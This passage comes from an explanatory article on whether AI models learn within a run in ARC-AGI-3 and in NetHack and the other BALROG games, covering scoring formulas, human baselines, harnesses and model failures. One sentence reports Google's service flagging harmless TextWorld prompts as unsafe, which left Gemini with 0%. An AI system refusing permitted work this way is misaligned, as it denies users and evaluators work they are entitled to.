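The model's knowledge of the colour code shows that it was already familiar with the test's format, whereas ARC Prize wants to be able to assume, when it reports official scores, that the format is new to the model. Chollet calls this ideal developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. The model's knowledge of the code proves much less about its scores. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and thousands of competition teams have worked on them, so an ordinary web crawl would pick up the code many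 times over. Knowing the code therefore isn't evidence that Google generated lookalikes or that any hidden puzzle leaked. It also doesn't show that familiarity helped the model solve anything, because the solution to a puzzle is the same whether 3 stands for green or yellow.

### Would training on invented games replace learning or teach it?

A developer could train a model on a million invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and the model might then play the private games well. ARC Prize thinks such dense coverage considerably reduces the need to adapt during the test, or removes it. As a rough illustration, if training covered 1,000 equally likely kinds of game and each informative move halved the list of candidates, the model would need about ten such moves to identify the game, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It would learn only which game it was in, like the model that recognises a known puzzle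 after three moves. ARC Prize suspects that this dependence on coverage is general, because today's models reason well mainly in domains where they have plenty of knowledge and where training could check their answers exactly. Epoch AI similarly thinks focused training could plausibly raise scores on its board game, and that AI companies haven't made it a priority.

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes using invented games to train language models rather than test them. According to the paper, models can learn a task if someone builds a training environment for it, but they struggle to perform, or quickly learn, tasks they haven't trained on. The proposed remedy is a growing curriculum of games chosen for their transfer value, meaning how far learning one game teaches a player to play another. If transfer value is high even between games that have little in common, training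 on a million invented games would be a sensible way to produce a good learner. Human players also come to ARC-AGI-3 after years of other games and puzzles, and their scores are not generally regarded as contaminated.

Lenton and colleagues provide some evidence for this more hopeful view. Besides systems that kept notes or programs, they tested one that updated Qwen's weights between puzzles, training it to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. They then froze the trained model and gave it the 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. It used 29% fewer points than the untrained version, while the systems that relied on notes reduced their point use little or not at all. The result improved further when the system trained on more rules by serving two or four users at once, each with 25 different rules. Since examples and wrong answers use up points, the trained model needed less feedback to solve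 puzzles whose rules it had never met.

But the unfamiliar puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, and a model can get better at grid puzzles by learning which rules their designers tend to use. Part of the improvement may also have come from copying how the stronger model used its tools. The experiment doesn't show whether the same training would help with a perverse text game or a board game.

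The two views lead to different predictions about games unlike the training material. If training on lookalike games has only replaced learning, the model's advantage should disappear as the games become stranger, and erasing what it gathered during a run should barely affect its play on familiar ones. If training has taught the model to learn, it may start a strange game badly but should recover after a few observations, and erasing those observations should make it play worse. Perverse rules are useful here because a model that relies on its expectations will play badly under them.

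High scores on the private games alone can't settle whether those games were new to the model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the semi-private games in one of ARC Prize's two harnesses. ARC Prize called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but denied that it amounted to general intelligence. Memorising the 25 public games can't explain the result, because the semi-private games are different. Training on imitations of the games could explain part of it, but only OpenAI knows whether the model had such training.

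## NetHack and the BALROG suite: known rules, new dungeons

NetHack separates what a model can know beforehand from what it must learn during play, because the rules are public but the dungeons are new in each game. The BALROG suite also includes five easier games, which help show where models that know the rules start to fail.

| Game | What the player does | Typical length in moves | Time a person needs to master it |
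|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows simple instructions in a grid, such as fetching a key | 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores a house and uses everyday objects by typing commands | 100 | Minutes |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing the words that make up the rules | 100 | Hours |
| MiniHack | Crosses mazes, fights in corridors and solves boulder puzzles in small pieces of NetHack | 100 | Hours |
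| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives in a small Minecraft-like world | 1,000 | Hours |
| NetHack | Descends more than 50 dungeon levels, takes an amulet and returns to the surface | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

Paglieri and colleagues have a model play each task between 5 and 25 times. Each playthrough uses a different random seed, the number from which the game generates its map. The model gets no examples of good play, and the prompt is not tailored to any particular model. In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, a playthrough scores 100 if the player completes the task and 0 otherwise. Crafter's score is the share of 22 milestones reached, and TextWorld's is the share of subtasks completed. The overall score is the average over the six games, so a model that scores 0 in NetHack could still reach 83%. Teams can enter a new model or a new way of prompting an existing one,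 and may change how much history the model sees.

In the first results, from late 2024, the best models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which averaged 32.6% and 32.3% of the available points. GPT-4o scored 78% in BabyAI but only 33% in Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, led in Baba Is AI with 44%. No model solved any of MiniHack's boulder puzzles, and NetHack scores were close to zero. Google's Gemini models got 0% in TextWorld because Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe.

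### What a NetHack percentage means

NetHack keeps a score of its own, but it is a poor guide to progress, since winners finish with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million points. Paglieri and colleagues therefore turned to a dataset of games played by people. For each dungeon level, they calculated how often players who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which measures how strong the character has become. If d is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches and x its highest experience level, then

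progression = 100 × max( P(win | d), P(win | x) )

BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* explains that the starting levels count as 0% and winning counts as 100%. In the best single run of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with images as well as text, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model averaged 0.48% over five runs, with a standard error of 0.48. The average and standard error can only be equal if four runs scored zero, so the best run must have scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%.

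The percentage is a person's chance of winning from that point, so a run that scores 20% doesn't mean that the model would win one game in five. The model's own chance may be much lower. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually built up a character who can survive there, but a model that hurries downstairs with a weak character gets the same credit. The formula also uses the highest levels reached, so dying a move later doesn't lower the score.

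### One life in one dungeon

In BALROG's standard setting, a NetHack run is a single playthrough, and death is permanent. Learning during the run therefore means using what the model has already discovered about that dungeon.

In NetHack, the explored part of the current level stays on the screen, so a model can see a corridor that it walked down long ago. The player has to remember other facts, such as when it last prayed, because prayer can rescue a dying character but works again only after a long wait. The dungeon also has side branches, and a player who has finished with one must find the way back to the main route. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a player who drinks an unknown potion, finds that it paralyses, and later throws potions of the same kind at enemies.

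The standard harness makes it hard to use such facts because its window holds only 16 observations. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, recorded playthroughs of more than 10,000 actions, of which this window covers at most 0.16%. A single recorded human game can take more than 700,000 tokens, so BALROG's designers considered it too expensive to show models whole games as examples.

Many models die, or run out of time, before forgetting can matter. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, had 14 models play NetHack one keystroke at a time, and the deepest dungeon level they reached averaged 1.19. Every playthrough starts on level 1, so at most 19% of them went any deeper, counting each model equally. A player who never leaves the first level sees very little it could learn from, so scores this low mostly measure first-attempt skill.

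### The record since 2024

The best NetHack score in 2024 was from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It averaged 1.57% over five runs, while GPT-4o scored 0.37%. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists later scores from the official leaderboard, including 6.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Fox and colleagues report that the best single run published there is GPT-6 Astra's, at 20.61%.

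Developers have also built harnesses specifically for NetHack. Kenny (2026) says in *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* that he has played for many years without winning and built a harness, Glyphbox, because he wondered whether current models could win. Glyphbox finds routes and explores automatically when the model tells it to, and it lets the model keep notes.

| Model | Harness | Playthroughs | Average progression | Best playthrough |
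|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | BALROG standard | 5 | 1.57% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | BALROG leaderboard | 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | BALROG leaderboard | 5 | 2.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BALROG leaderboard | 5 | 6.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG leaderboard | 5 | not given | 20.61% |
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox | 37 | not given | 12.56% |
| GPT-5.6 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with a complete log | 10 | not given | 25.66% |

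The averages come from so few playthroughs that one good game can change the models' ranking. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.8% with a standard error of 3.2. Four playthroughs at 3.6% and one at 19.6% would produce exactly that average and standard error, as would other combinations. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 2.6% with a standard error of 0.3. These scores are weak evidence that the newer model plays worse, or that 6.8% was the level models had reached at the time.

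Best playthroughs are even harder to compare, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 20.61% in 5 attempts and GPT-5.2's was 12.56% in 37, so the gap probably understates the difference in skill. GPT-5.6's 25.66% is weak evidence that it plays better than GPT-6 Astra, because it had ten attempts, a file system, Python and a prompt full of advice about the game. The leaderboard's standard agent has no tools. Scores have clearly risen since 2024, but none of these playthroughs came near winning.

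### Faster progress in Baba Is You

Scores in other games in the suite have risen much more. GPT-4o's 33% in Crafter was among the better results of 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 57.3%. In MiniHack, where scores had been near zero, Gemini 3 Pro completed 40% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 27.5%.

Baba Is You, the commercial puzzle game behind Baba Is AI, shows the sharpest change. In August 2026, Migdał tested models on the original game's levels, using coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code as harnesses (*Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*). The models had three attempts at each of eight introductory levels, and five models solved all eight. Models that solved at least seven went on to 15 harder levels, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 14 of the 15. None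 of the 14 models that tried the last level, Sunken Temple, solved it.

Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 6 of the 15 harder levels for $269. The next version, Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 14 for $56, though one took it almost three hours. Because the game has been popular for years, Migdał checked for signs that the models had memorized the solutions and found none.

These results can't be compared directly with the 44% from 2024, because BALROG uses its own simpler puzzles and asks for one move at a time. Even so, models that solve almost everything in a hard commercial puzzle game have plainly improved at it. They have mostly improved at planning. A level of Baba Is You displays its whole map and current rules, and a player who makes a mistake can undo it or start again. Claude Opus 5 averaged only seven exchanges with the game per introductory level, which gave it few chances to learn by trial. Qwen3.8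 27B, a small open model, tried to work out whole solutions without testing anything on the board and succeeded in 21% of its attempts. Migdał concludes that the game calls for a balance of thinking and testing.

NetHack lacks most of these advantages. The map is hidden until the player explores it, a game can take a hundred times as many moves, and a single mistake can end it. A model could therefore become much better at Baba Is You without getting much further in NetHack, even if its ability to learn during a run had not changed.

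### What would a player who knew everything still get wrong?

Failures in NetHack are easier to sort if we imagine a player who already knows every rule, the layout of the current dungeon and the effect of every item in it. Any failure that this player would still have isn't a failure to learn, because the player has nothing left to learn.

The oddest failures of 2024 belong in that group. Models often walked up the staircase on the first level soon after the start, which leaves the dungeon and ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked the same models about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly said that leaving would be fatal. Models also died from overeating, although the prompt had advised against it. They had the relevant knowledge in their weights, and in the second case in the context too, but didn't act on it, so giving them more facts about the dungeon would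 not have prevented these failures.

Harness designers now try to close this gap with reminders. Fox and colleagues forbid their agents to take the staircase on level 1, warn them against eating old corpses, and recommend engraving a protective word on the floor to keep attackers away. These reminders may well help, but they make the results harder to compare with earlier scores.

#### Reading the map and walking through it

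Moving around causes much more of the trouble. In the 2024 tests, agents let monsters corner them in narrow passages, and even in BabyAI they struggled to put one object next to another. NetHack draws its map with keyboard characters, so "two squares north-east of the door" is a relation between characters on different lines of text. Adding images didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's average over the suite dropped from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%.

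Cupiał and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BALROG, measured how much of the failure comes from such low-level control. They wrote CodeHack, a library of 78 small Python programs for NetHack that do things like explore the level, fight an adjacent monster or make an emergency escape. Each program plays a series of moves and returns control to the model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as an injury. The researchers had models play with single keystrokes only, with these programs only, or with both. In all three conditions, the same software tracked the map and inventory, so agents using keystrokes didn't have to remember them unaided.

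| Average over 14 models | Keystrokes | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per playthrough | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Using skills instead of keystrokes nearly tripled progression and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its playthroughs with skills and in 3% with keystrokes. On seven MiniHack tasks, skills raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average. With skills, it almost always completed the three corridor tasks, which mainly test navigation. In a fight that requires picking up and using a magic wand, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%.

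The model, its knowledge and the amount of hidden information were the same in each condition, but who worked out the individual steps changed. This strongly suggests that many of the early deaths come from poor control, which could also affect a player who knew everything. The experiment doesn't isolate control perfectly, because the programs contain their programmers' knowledge of good play, such as when to flee. They also cut the number of calls to the model by a factor of five. If the model sees a fixed number of recent exchanges, each exchange now covers more of the game, so its history reaches further back.

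People wrote the programs in advance, so the higher scores don't reflect learning by the model either. Two of GPT-5's playthroughs show something closer to adaptation, because the agent changed its method after seeing it fail. In one, the agent was shut in a vault, and a guard demanded that it drop its gold. No program did this, so after several useless calls the agent dropped the gold with single keystrokes, walked out, and resumed the exploring program. In the other, the program for ranged combat did nothing when called, so the agent threw its javelin by hand.

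Even with skills, 1.98% is a very low score. Cupiał and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to difficulties with fine tactical control, rare knowledge of the game, long-term management of supplies and strategic planning. Complete knowledge of the game would remove only the second of these difficulties.

They also trained two small models on NetHack, updating the weights and using the change in the game's own score as the reward. Qwen3.5-4B, playing with skills, improved from 1.49% to 4.36%, or to 5.25% when it first trained on games played by a stronger model. With keystrokes alone, the same kind of training took it from 0.29% to 1.94%. These gains are not evidence of learning within a run, but they show that a very small model can gain a lot from experience in NetHack. The frozen models of 2024 and 2025 also gathered experience in every playthrough but gained much less from it.

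#### Planning and going in circles

Models also fail at planning when they have all the information they need. MiniHack's boulder puzzles show the player the whole board, but one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and the 2024 models solved none of them. The hardest quest that Cupiał and colleagues tried combines exploration, item use and combat. GPT-5 completed it in 25% of attempts with skills and never with keystrokes. Since the skills handled the individual steps, at least some of the failures with skills probably came from choosing the wrong sequence of steps.

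Going in circles is a different kind of failure. One TextWorld task hides a coin in a house, and the models returned to rooms they had already searched while missing others. They had seen that those rooms were empty but didn't use that information, which looks like a failure to learn within a run. The harness is partly to blame, though, because a model with a record of only the last 16 rooms may no longer know that it searched the kitchen 20 moves ago.

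#### Notes that don't help

An agent that fails only because it forgets should do well once it can write things down. Wu and colleagues gave files to Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model. After each move, the agent decides what to record, and before the next one, it decides what to look up. In NetHack, the model scored 0.00% without files and 0.42% with them, which is hardly an improvement given the standard error of 0.37.

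Wu and colleagues then gave the complete records of the agent's games to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which looked for problems in the notes and rewrote the agent's prompts, file layout and code. They kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's average score on the same fixed seeds. In NetHack, Claude found that the agent's map file had filled up with thousands of duplicate coordinates that made the useful ones hard to find, so it switched to a format that stores each coordinate once. After two rounds of changes, the agent scored 1.57% in NetHack. Its score rose from 25.0% to 47.3% in Crafter and from 7.5% to 27.5% in MiniHack.

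Filling a file with duplicates is a failure to learn, since the agent had found the information but stored it in a form it couldn't use. But the fix came from another model that read the records after the games were over, so it amounts to better advice in the harness. Wu and colleagues credit the gains to memory alone, but the rewrites also changed prompts that affect how the agent plays. Some of the gain in NetHack may also be luck, since the procedure keeps whatever scores higher on a few noisy games. Training a separate copy of Qwen to handle the notes then raised the NetHack score from 1.57% to 1.85%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

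#### Five lives in the same dungeon

Fox and colleagues used a harness that appends every observation and action to a log file, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to write down. The agent searches the file with Python or text-search commands. They also changed the game's usual conditions so that an agent plays five times in a row in the same dungeon and can still search the log from earlier lives. The five playthroughs therefore form one run. For comparison, a second set of agents had the same tools and could save notes but got no log.

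All agents did poorly on the first playthrough, and the log helped only modestly, but its advantage grew in later playthroughs. GPT-5.6's best score in five playthroughs averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3 reached 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The best single playthrough with the log scored 40.8%, almost twice the leaderboard record.

Part of the rise over five playthroughs is automatic, since the best of five scores on a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. But the agents without a log also had five attempts, so this effect alone can't explain why those with one did about twice as well. Several agents with a log scored below 5% in their first one or two lives and later reached 20% to 40%, which also suggests learning. These results, from ten runs per condition for GPT-5.6 and fifteen for Kimi K3, are the best evidence so far that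 frozen models can learn from their own earlier play in NetHack, at least if the harness keeps a full record of it.

What they learned is less clear. All five lives take place in the same dungeon, so an agent may have become better at NetHack or may just have looked up where the stairs were. Either would count as learning within a run, but only the first would help in a new dungeon. Playing a sixth time with the old log and a new seed would show which it was. In ordinary NetHack, where each game has a new dungeon, an agent could still use its log to avoid an old mistake, but it would have to find the stairs again.

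## ARC-AGI-3: games built to be unseen

A NetHack player has the published rules and only needs to discover the dungeon. An ARC-AGI-3 player must also work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial models scored below 1%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. Because ARC Prize keeps the test games private, this rise is some of the best evidence that frozen models have become better at unfamiliar games. It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from learning during the run.

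### A game as the player meets it

The public game cd82 opens on a grid with a container on it and a pattern in the top left corner. The player also gets a list of available actions. A game has at most five keys, which have numbers instead of names, and no text explains what the container is for or how to win.

The player presses keys to find out what they do. An action can return several frames, which play like a short animation. Key 3 turns the container and key 5 applies paint. A player who combines these two discoveries will see that the container's direction decides where the paint goes, and that the pattern in the corner is the picture to copy. After that, the player only has to turn the container the right way and paint. The next level then begins, again without explanation.

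According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 11 people tried the game cd82 and eight finished all six levels. Two never got past the second level, which ARC Prize takes as a sign that the game is hard at first but not especially hard afterwards.

The 25 public games have between six and ten levels each, and the first level is a deliberately easy tutorial. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, later levels should be harder because they combine mechanics, and a game that just enlarges the same puzzle is badly designed. In ar25, for example, things move in mirror image on level 1, and on level 2 the player can also move the axis of the mirror. A player who got through level 1 without noticing the mirror has to work out both mechanics at once on level 2.

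### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% at launch and frontier AI scored 0.26%. The human figure comes from a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's separate account of the study counts 458 participants.) Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Like the models, they knew which actions were available but did not know that the games came from ARC Prize.

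Each person had one attempt at each game. They could restart the level they were on but could not go back to one they had finished. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. ARC Prize excluded a few sessions in which people skipped quickly from game to game, apparently looking for easy ones.

About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the collection only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize removed or reworked games that fell short. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that at least two people finished each of the 135 games without having seen it before. It doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game, or that any one person finished them all.

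ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. Many who didn't finish probably gave up. The median failed attempt across all the candidate games lasted 5.9 minutes, far below the time limit, so more patient or better-paid players might have done better.

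### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of moves a model makes on a level with the number people made on their first attempt. Thinking and tool use don't count as moves. ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of moves among people who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it.

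Let h be the baseline and a the number of moves the model made. The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and a level the model doesn't complete scores 0. The score for a game is a weighted average, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the model completed the first k,

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

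The total is the plain average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model completes the first three at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 of human efficiency before it gets stuck:

| Level | Human moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
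| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25/15 = 15%, although the model completed 60% of the levels. Without the squaring it would be 23%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as people do. The weights also lower the score, which would be 30% if it were a plain average of the five level scores. ARC Prize gives early levels little weight because a model may win them by chance. The first part of the formula for E limits a model that completes three of five levels to 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays them.

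The cap of 1.15 on each level stops a single shortcut from dominating a game's score. If people needed 20 moves and a model found an exploit that took two, the squared ratio would be 100. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits a level score to 115%, but its equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation sets the maximum level score at 1.15, and the formula above follows it. A model that reached the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and took twice as many moves as people on the last would score 85% under the documentation and 96.5% under the paper's equation.

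ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that until 14 April 2026, the cap was 1.0 and the baseline was the second-best person instead of the median. ARC Prize changed both rules, making scoring easier for people and models, after noticing that one unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach and that people who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%.

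#### The cut-off

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It argues that this hardly affects scores, since a model that finished at exactly that point would earn only (1/5)² = 4% for the level. But that argument covers only the level where the model was stopped, and the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3.

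If a model needed six times the human number of moves to understand level 2 of a five-level game and then matched people on everything else, it would score 87% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it. This case is extreme, but it shows the problem with slow learners, who take a long time to understand something and then use it well. RHAE with a cut-off gives such a player nearly the same score as one who never understands the game.

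#### What a typical person would score

momom2, a pseudonymous critic, compares the slogan about humans and AI to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Part of the complaint is that ARC Prize takes the baseline only from people who succeeded and calls it 100% without looking at how everyone else did. As a criticism of the slogan, this is fair. Whether the gap at launch was an artefact of the scoring is a separate matter, which the public data can help settle.

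Ten people tried ka59, a game with seven levels. Three finished it, one completed six levels, one completed five, two completed one, and three completed none. If they had all matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 44%. The baseline is the median for people who complete a level, so at least half of them match it, and the average can't be below about 22%. Opus 4.7, a Claude model from spring 2026, scored 2.04% on the same game. The people's average was far below 100%, but at least ten times the model's score.

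The same can't be said with confidence about the semi-private games that produce the official scores, because ARC Prize has released human data only for the public ones. It has also contradicted itself about which set is harder. It calls the private games much more difficult for both people and AI in *ARC-AGI-3*, but its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

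### From search programs to GPT-6 Astra

The first competition, in summer 2025, rewarded search. Entrants could practise on three public games, and ARC Prize tested them on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, about 14,000 per level. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In the public game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it found what was clickable, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Blind Squirrel, a graph-building program, came second with 6.71% and 13 levels. Whenever it made progress, it retrained a small network to rank its next moves.

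Both programs learned during play by changing their networks' weights, so they were not frozen. Fluxonian, an entry that combined a language model with a small special-purpose programming language, completed only five levels but scored 8.04% because it needed far fewer actions for each. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been too easy to win by random search. For the full release, it limited random wins to one in 10,000 attempts per level, though it allows more on the tutorial level.

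The scores below are all from the semi-private games. They aren't comparable with the preview scores, which came from different games and an earlier version of the scoring.

| Published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March 2026, rescored in April | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March 2026, rescored in April | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March 2026, rescored in April | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
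| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| About 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. If every game had six levels, a model could get that score by playing level 1 as well as people do in five of the 55 games and scoring nothing on any other level.

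When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the harness slightly, rewriting the instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, because it estimated that this would cost $40,000. Some of the rise from 0.50% to 1.5% may therefore come from the new wording. The new wording is very unlikely to explain the rise to 30%, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8% in July.

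ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, bringing the total to six of 25. ARC Prize had little time and tested the model only on its "high" reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on its own "high" setting, so the gap between the two models may be closer to 25 points than 33, if different companies' settings are comparable at all.

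ARC Prize runs each test only once. With 55 games, the standard error of a score like Astra's is at most about 6.5 points. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is much larger than that, but the gap between Astra's two highest settings (62.7% and 59.3%) is smaller.

Differences in spending may also affect the scores. ARC Prize's policy limits a single run to $10,000, but Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Opus 4.8 also went slightly over the limit, and ARC Prize responded by announcing a maximum cost for each game. If that maximum ended some models' games early but not Astra's, their scores would be too low compared with Astra's.

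#### The open-source competition

Since March 2026, ARC Prize has also run a competition on the fully private games. Entrants can't call commercial models and must publish their code to receive prize money. ARC Prize awarded the first milestone prizes for entries up to 30 June and has scheduled the final results for 4 December.

The winning entry, The Duck, runs the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and plays by writing Python. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the context fills up, the harness deletes the oldest messages. Tufa Labs, which built both The Duck and StochasticGoose, found that hand-made tools lowered The Duck's scores and that the model did better when it improvised.

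The second-place entry, Reki, sends images of the board to Gemma-4-31B, another open model, which returns a short plan and its next one to four actions. About every ten steps, the model also rewrites a short reflection on the game so far. A separate rule that people wrote in advance provides a crude form of within-run learning: it detects when clicking on a type of object never changes anything and avoids such clicks for the rest of the level. The third entry, forge, uses the same basic design but adds machinery for proposing several actions and choosing between them, although that machinery was switched off in its best run.

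### Why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize records every move in a game, along with any reasoning the model provides. After GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, ARC Prize staff reviewed the two models' replays of the public games. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asks the model to explain its reasoning. The findings for GPT-5.5 therefore come from different runs than its score.

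The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it could help. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that key 3 turned the container, and by step 6 what key 5 did with the paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then paint to match the pattern, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it had found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was wrongly treating changes in the top row as a sign of progress, and it again scored 0%.

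Both models also wasted moves by mistaking the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, and it treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player fills a board with one colour. Such guesses are a reasonable way to begin, but the models treated a visual resemblance as a full explanation of how the game worked.

Winning a level could make later play worse. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level. Opus's score of 2.04% implies a human baseline of about 28 moves, so people weren't much faster. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, but by then Opus had turned its mistake into a rule that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Information from earlier in the run made later play worse, so its effect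 was negative under the definition of within-run learning.

In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement by step 4 and completed level 1. At step 227, on level 2, it discovered that the axis could be moved, but then it invented rules about punching holes and flipping things. It scored 0.15%. If it completed only level 1, it must have used more than four times as many moves there as people did, so recognising the mirrored movement early did not make it efficient.

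ARC Prize attributes "wrong compression" to Opus 4.7 and "failure to compress" to GPT-5.5. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it identified the two targets and the second character the player can switch to, but made no plan based on them.

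ARC Prize calls the first failure the most common but doesn't say how often each occurred, and it picked its examples to illustrate the failures. The harness may also have contributed to them. It drops private reasoning, so a model that wavers between theories may have lost the arguments that led it to the right one. That could explain GPT-5.5's behaviour better than Opus 4.7's, since Opus held on to its theories too long.

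### What Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra's replays differ mainly in their notes. ARC Prize describes these as an algebraic shorthand that Astra invents for each game. The game s5i5 has coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, and Astra refers to each by its colour number. The note "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" lists the cells to click to shorten mechanism 9, rotate, and lengthen mechanism 14. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan of three changes in the order they must happen. A note from level 8, the last in the game, records the current rotation and the length of each mechanism.

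These notes connect an action to its effect and the effect to a plan, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. They are also short. On the Standard harness, a model keeps old information mainly through its visible replies, so a compact, accurate description is more useful than a long one. Such a description also makes mistakes easier to find. If a note gives a mechanism's length as 2 and the screen shows 3, the model can see that something is wrong, whereas "click each target to fill it" has no number to check.

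Other models have made notes of this kind, but ARC Prize thinks Astra's stand out for their precision and density. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before. The two highest-scoring models worked in a similar way, which suggests that good notation helps. It doesn't show that the notation caused the higher scores, since a model that understands a game better will also describe it better.

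### Learning and reasoning on the later levels

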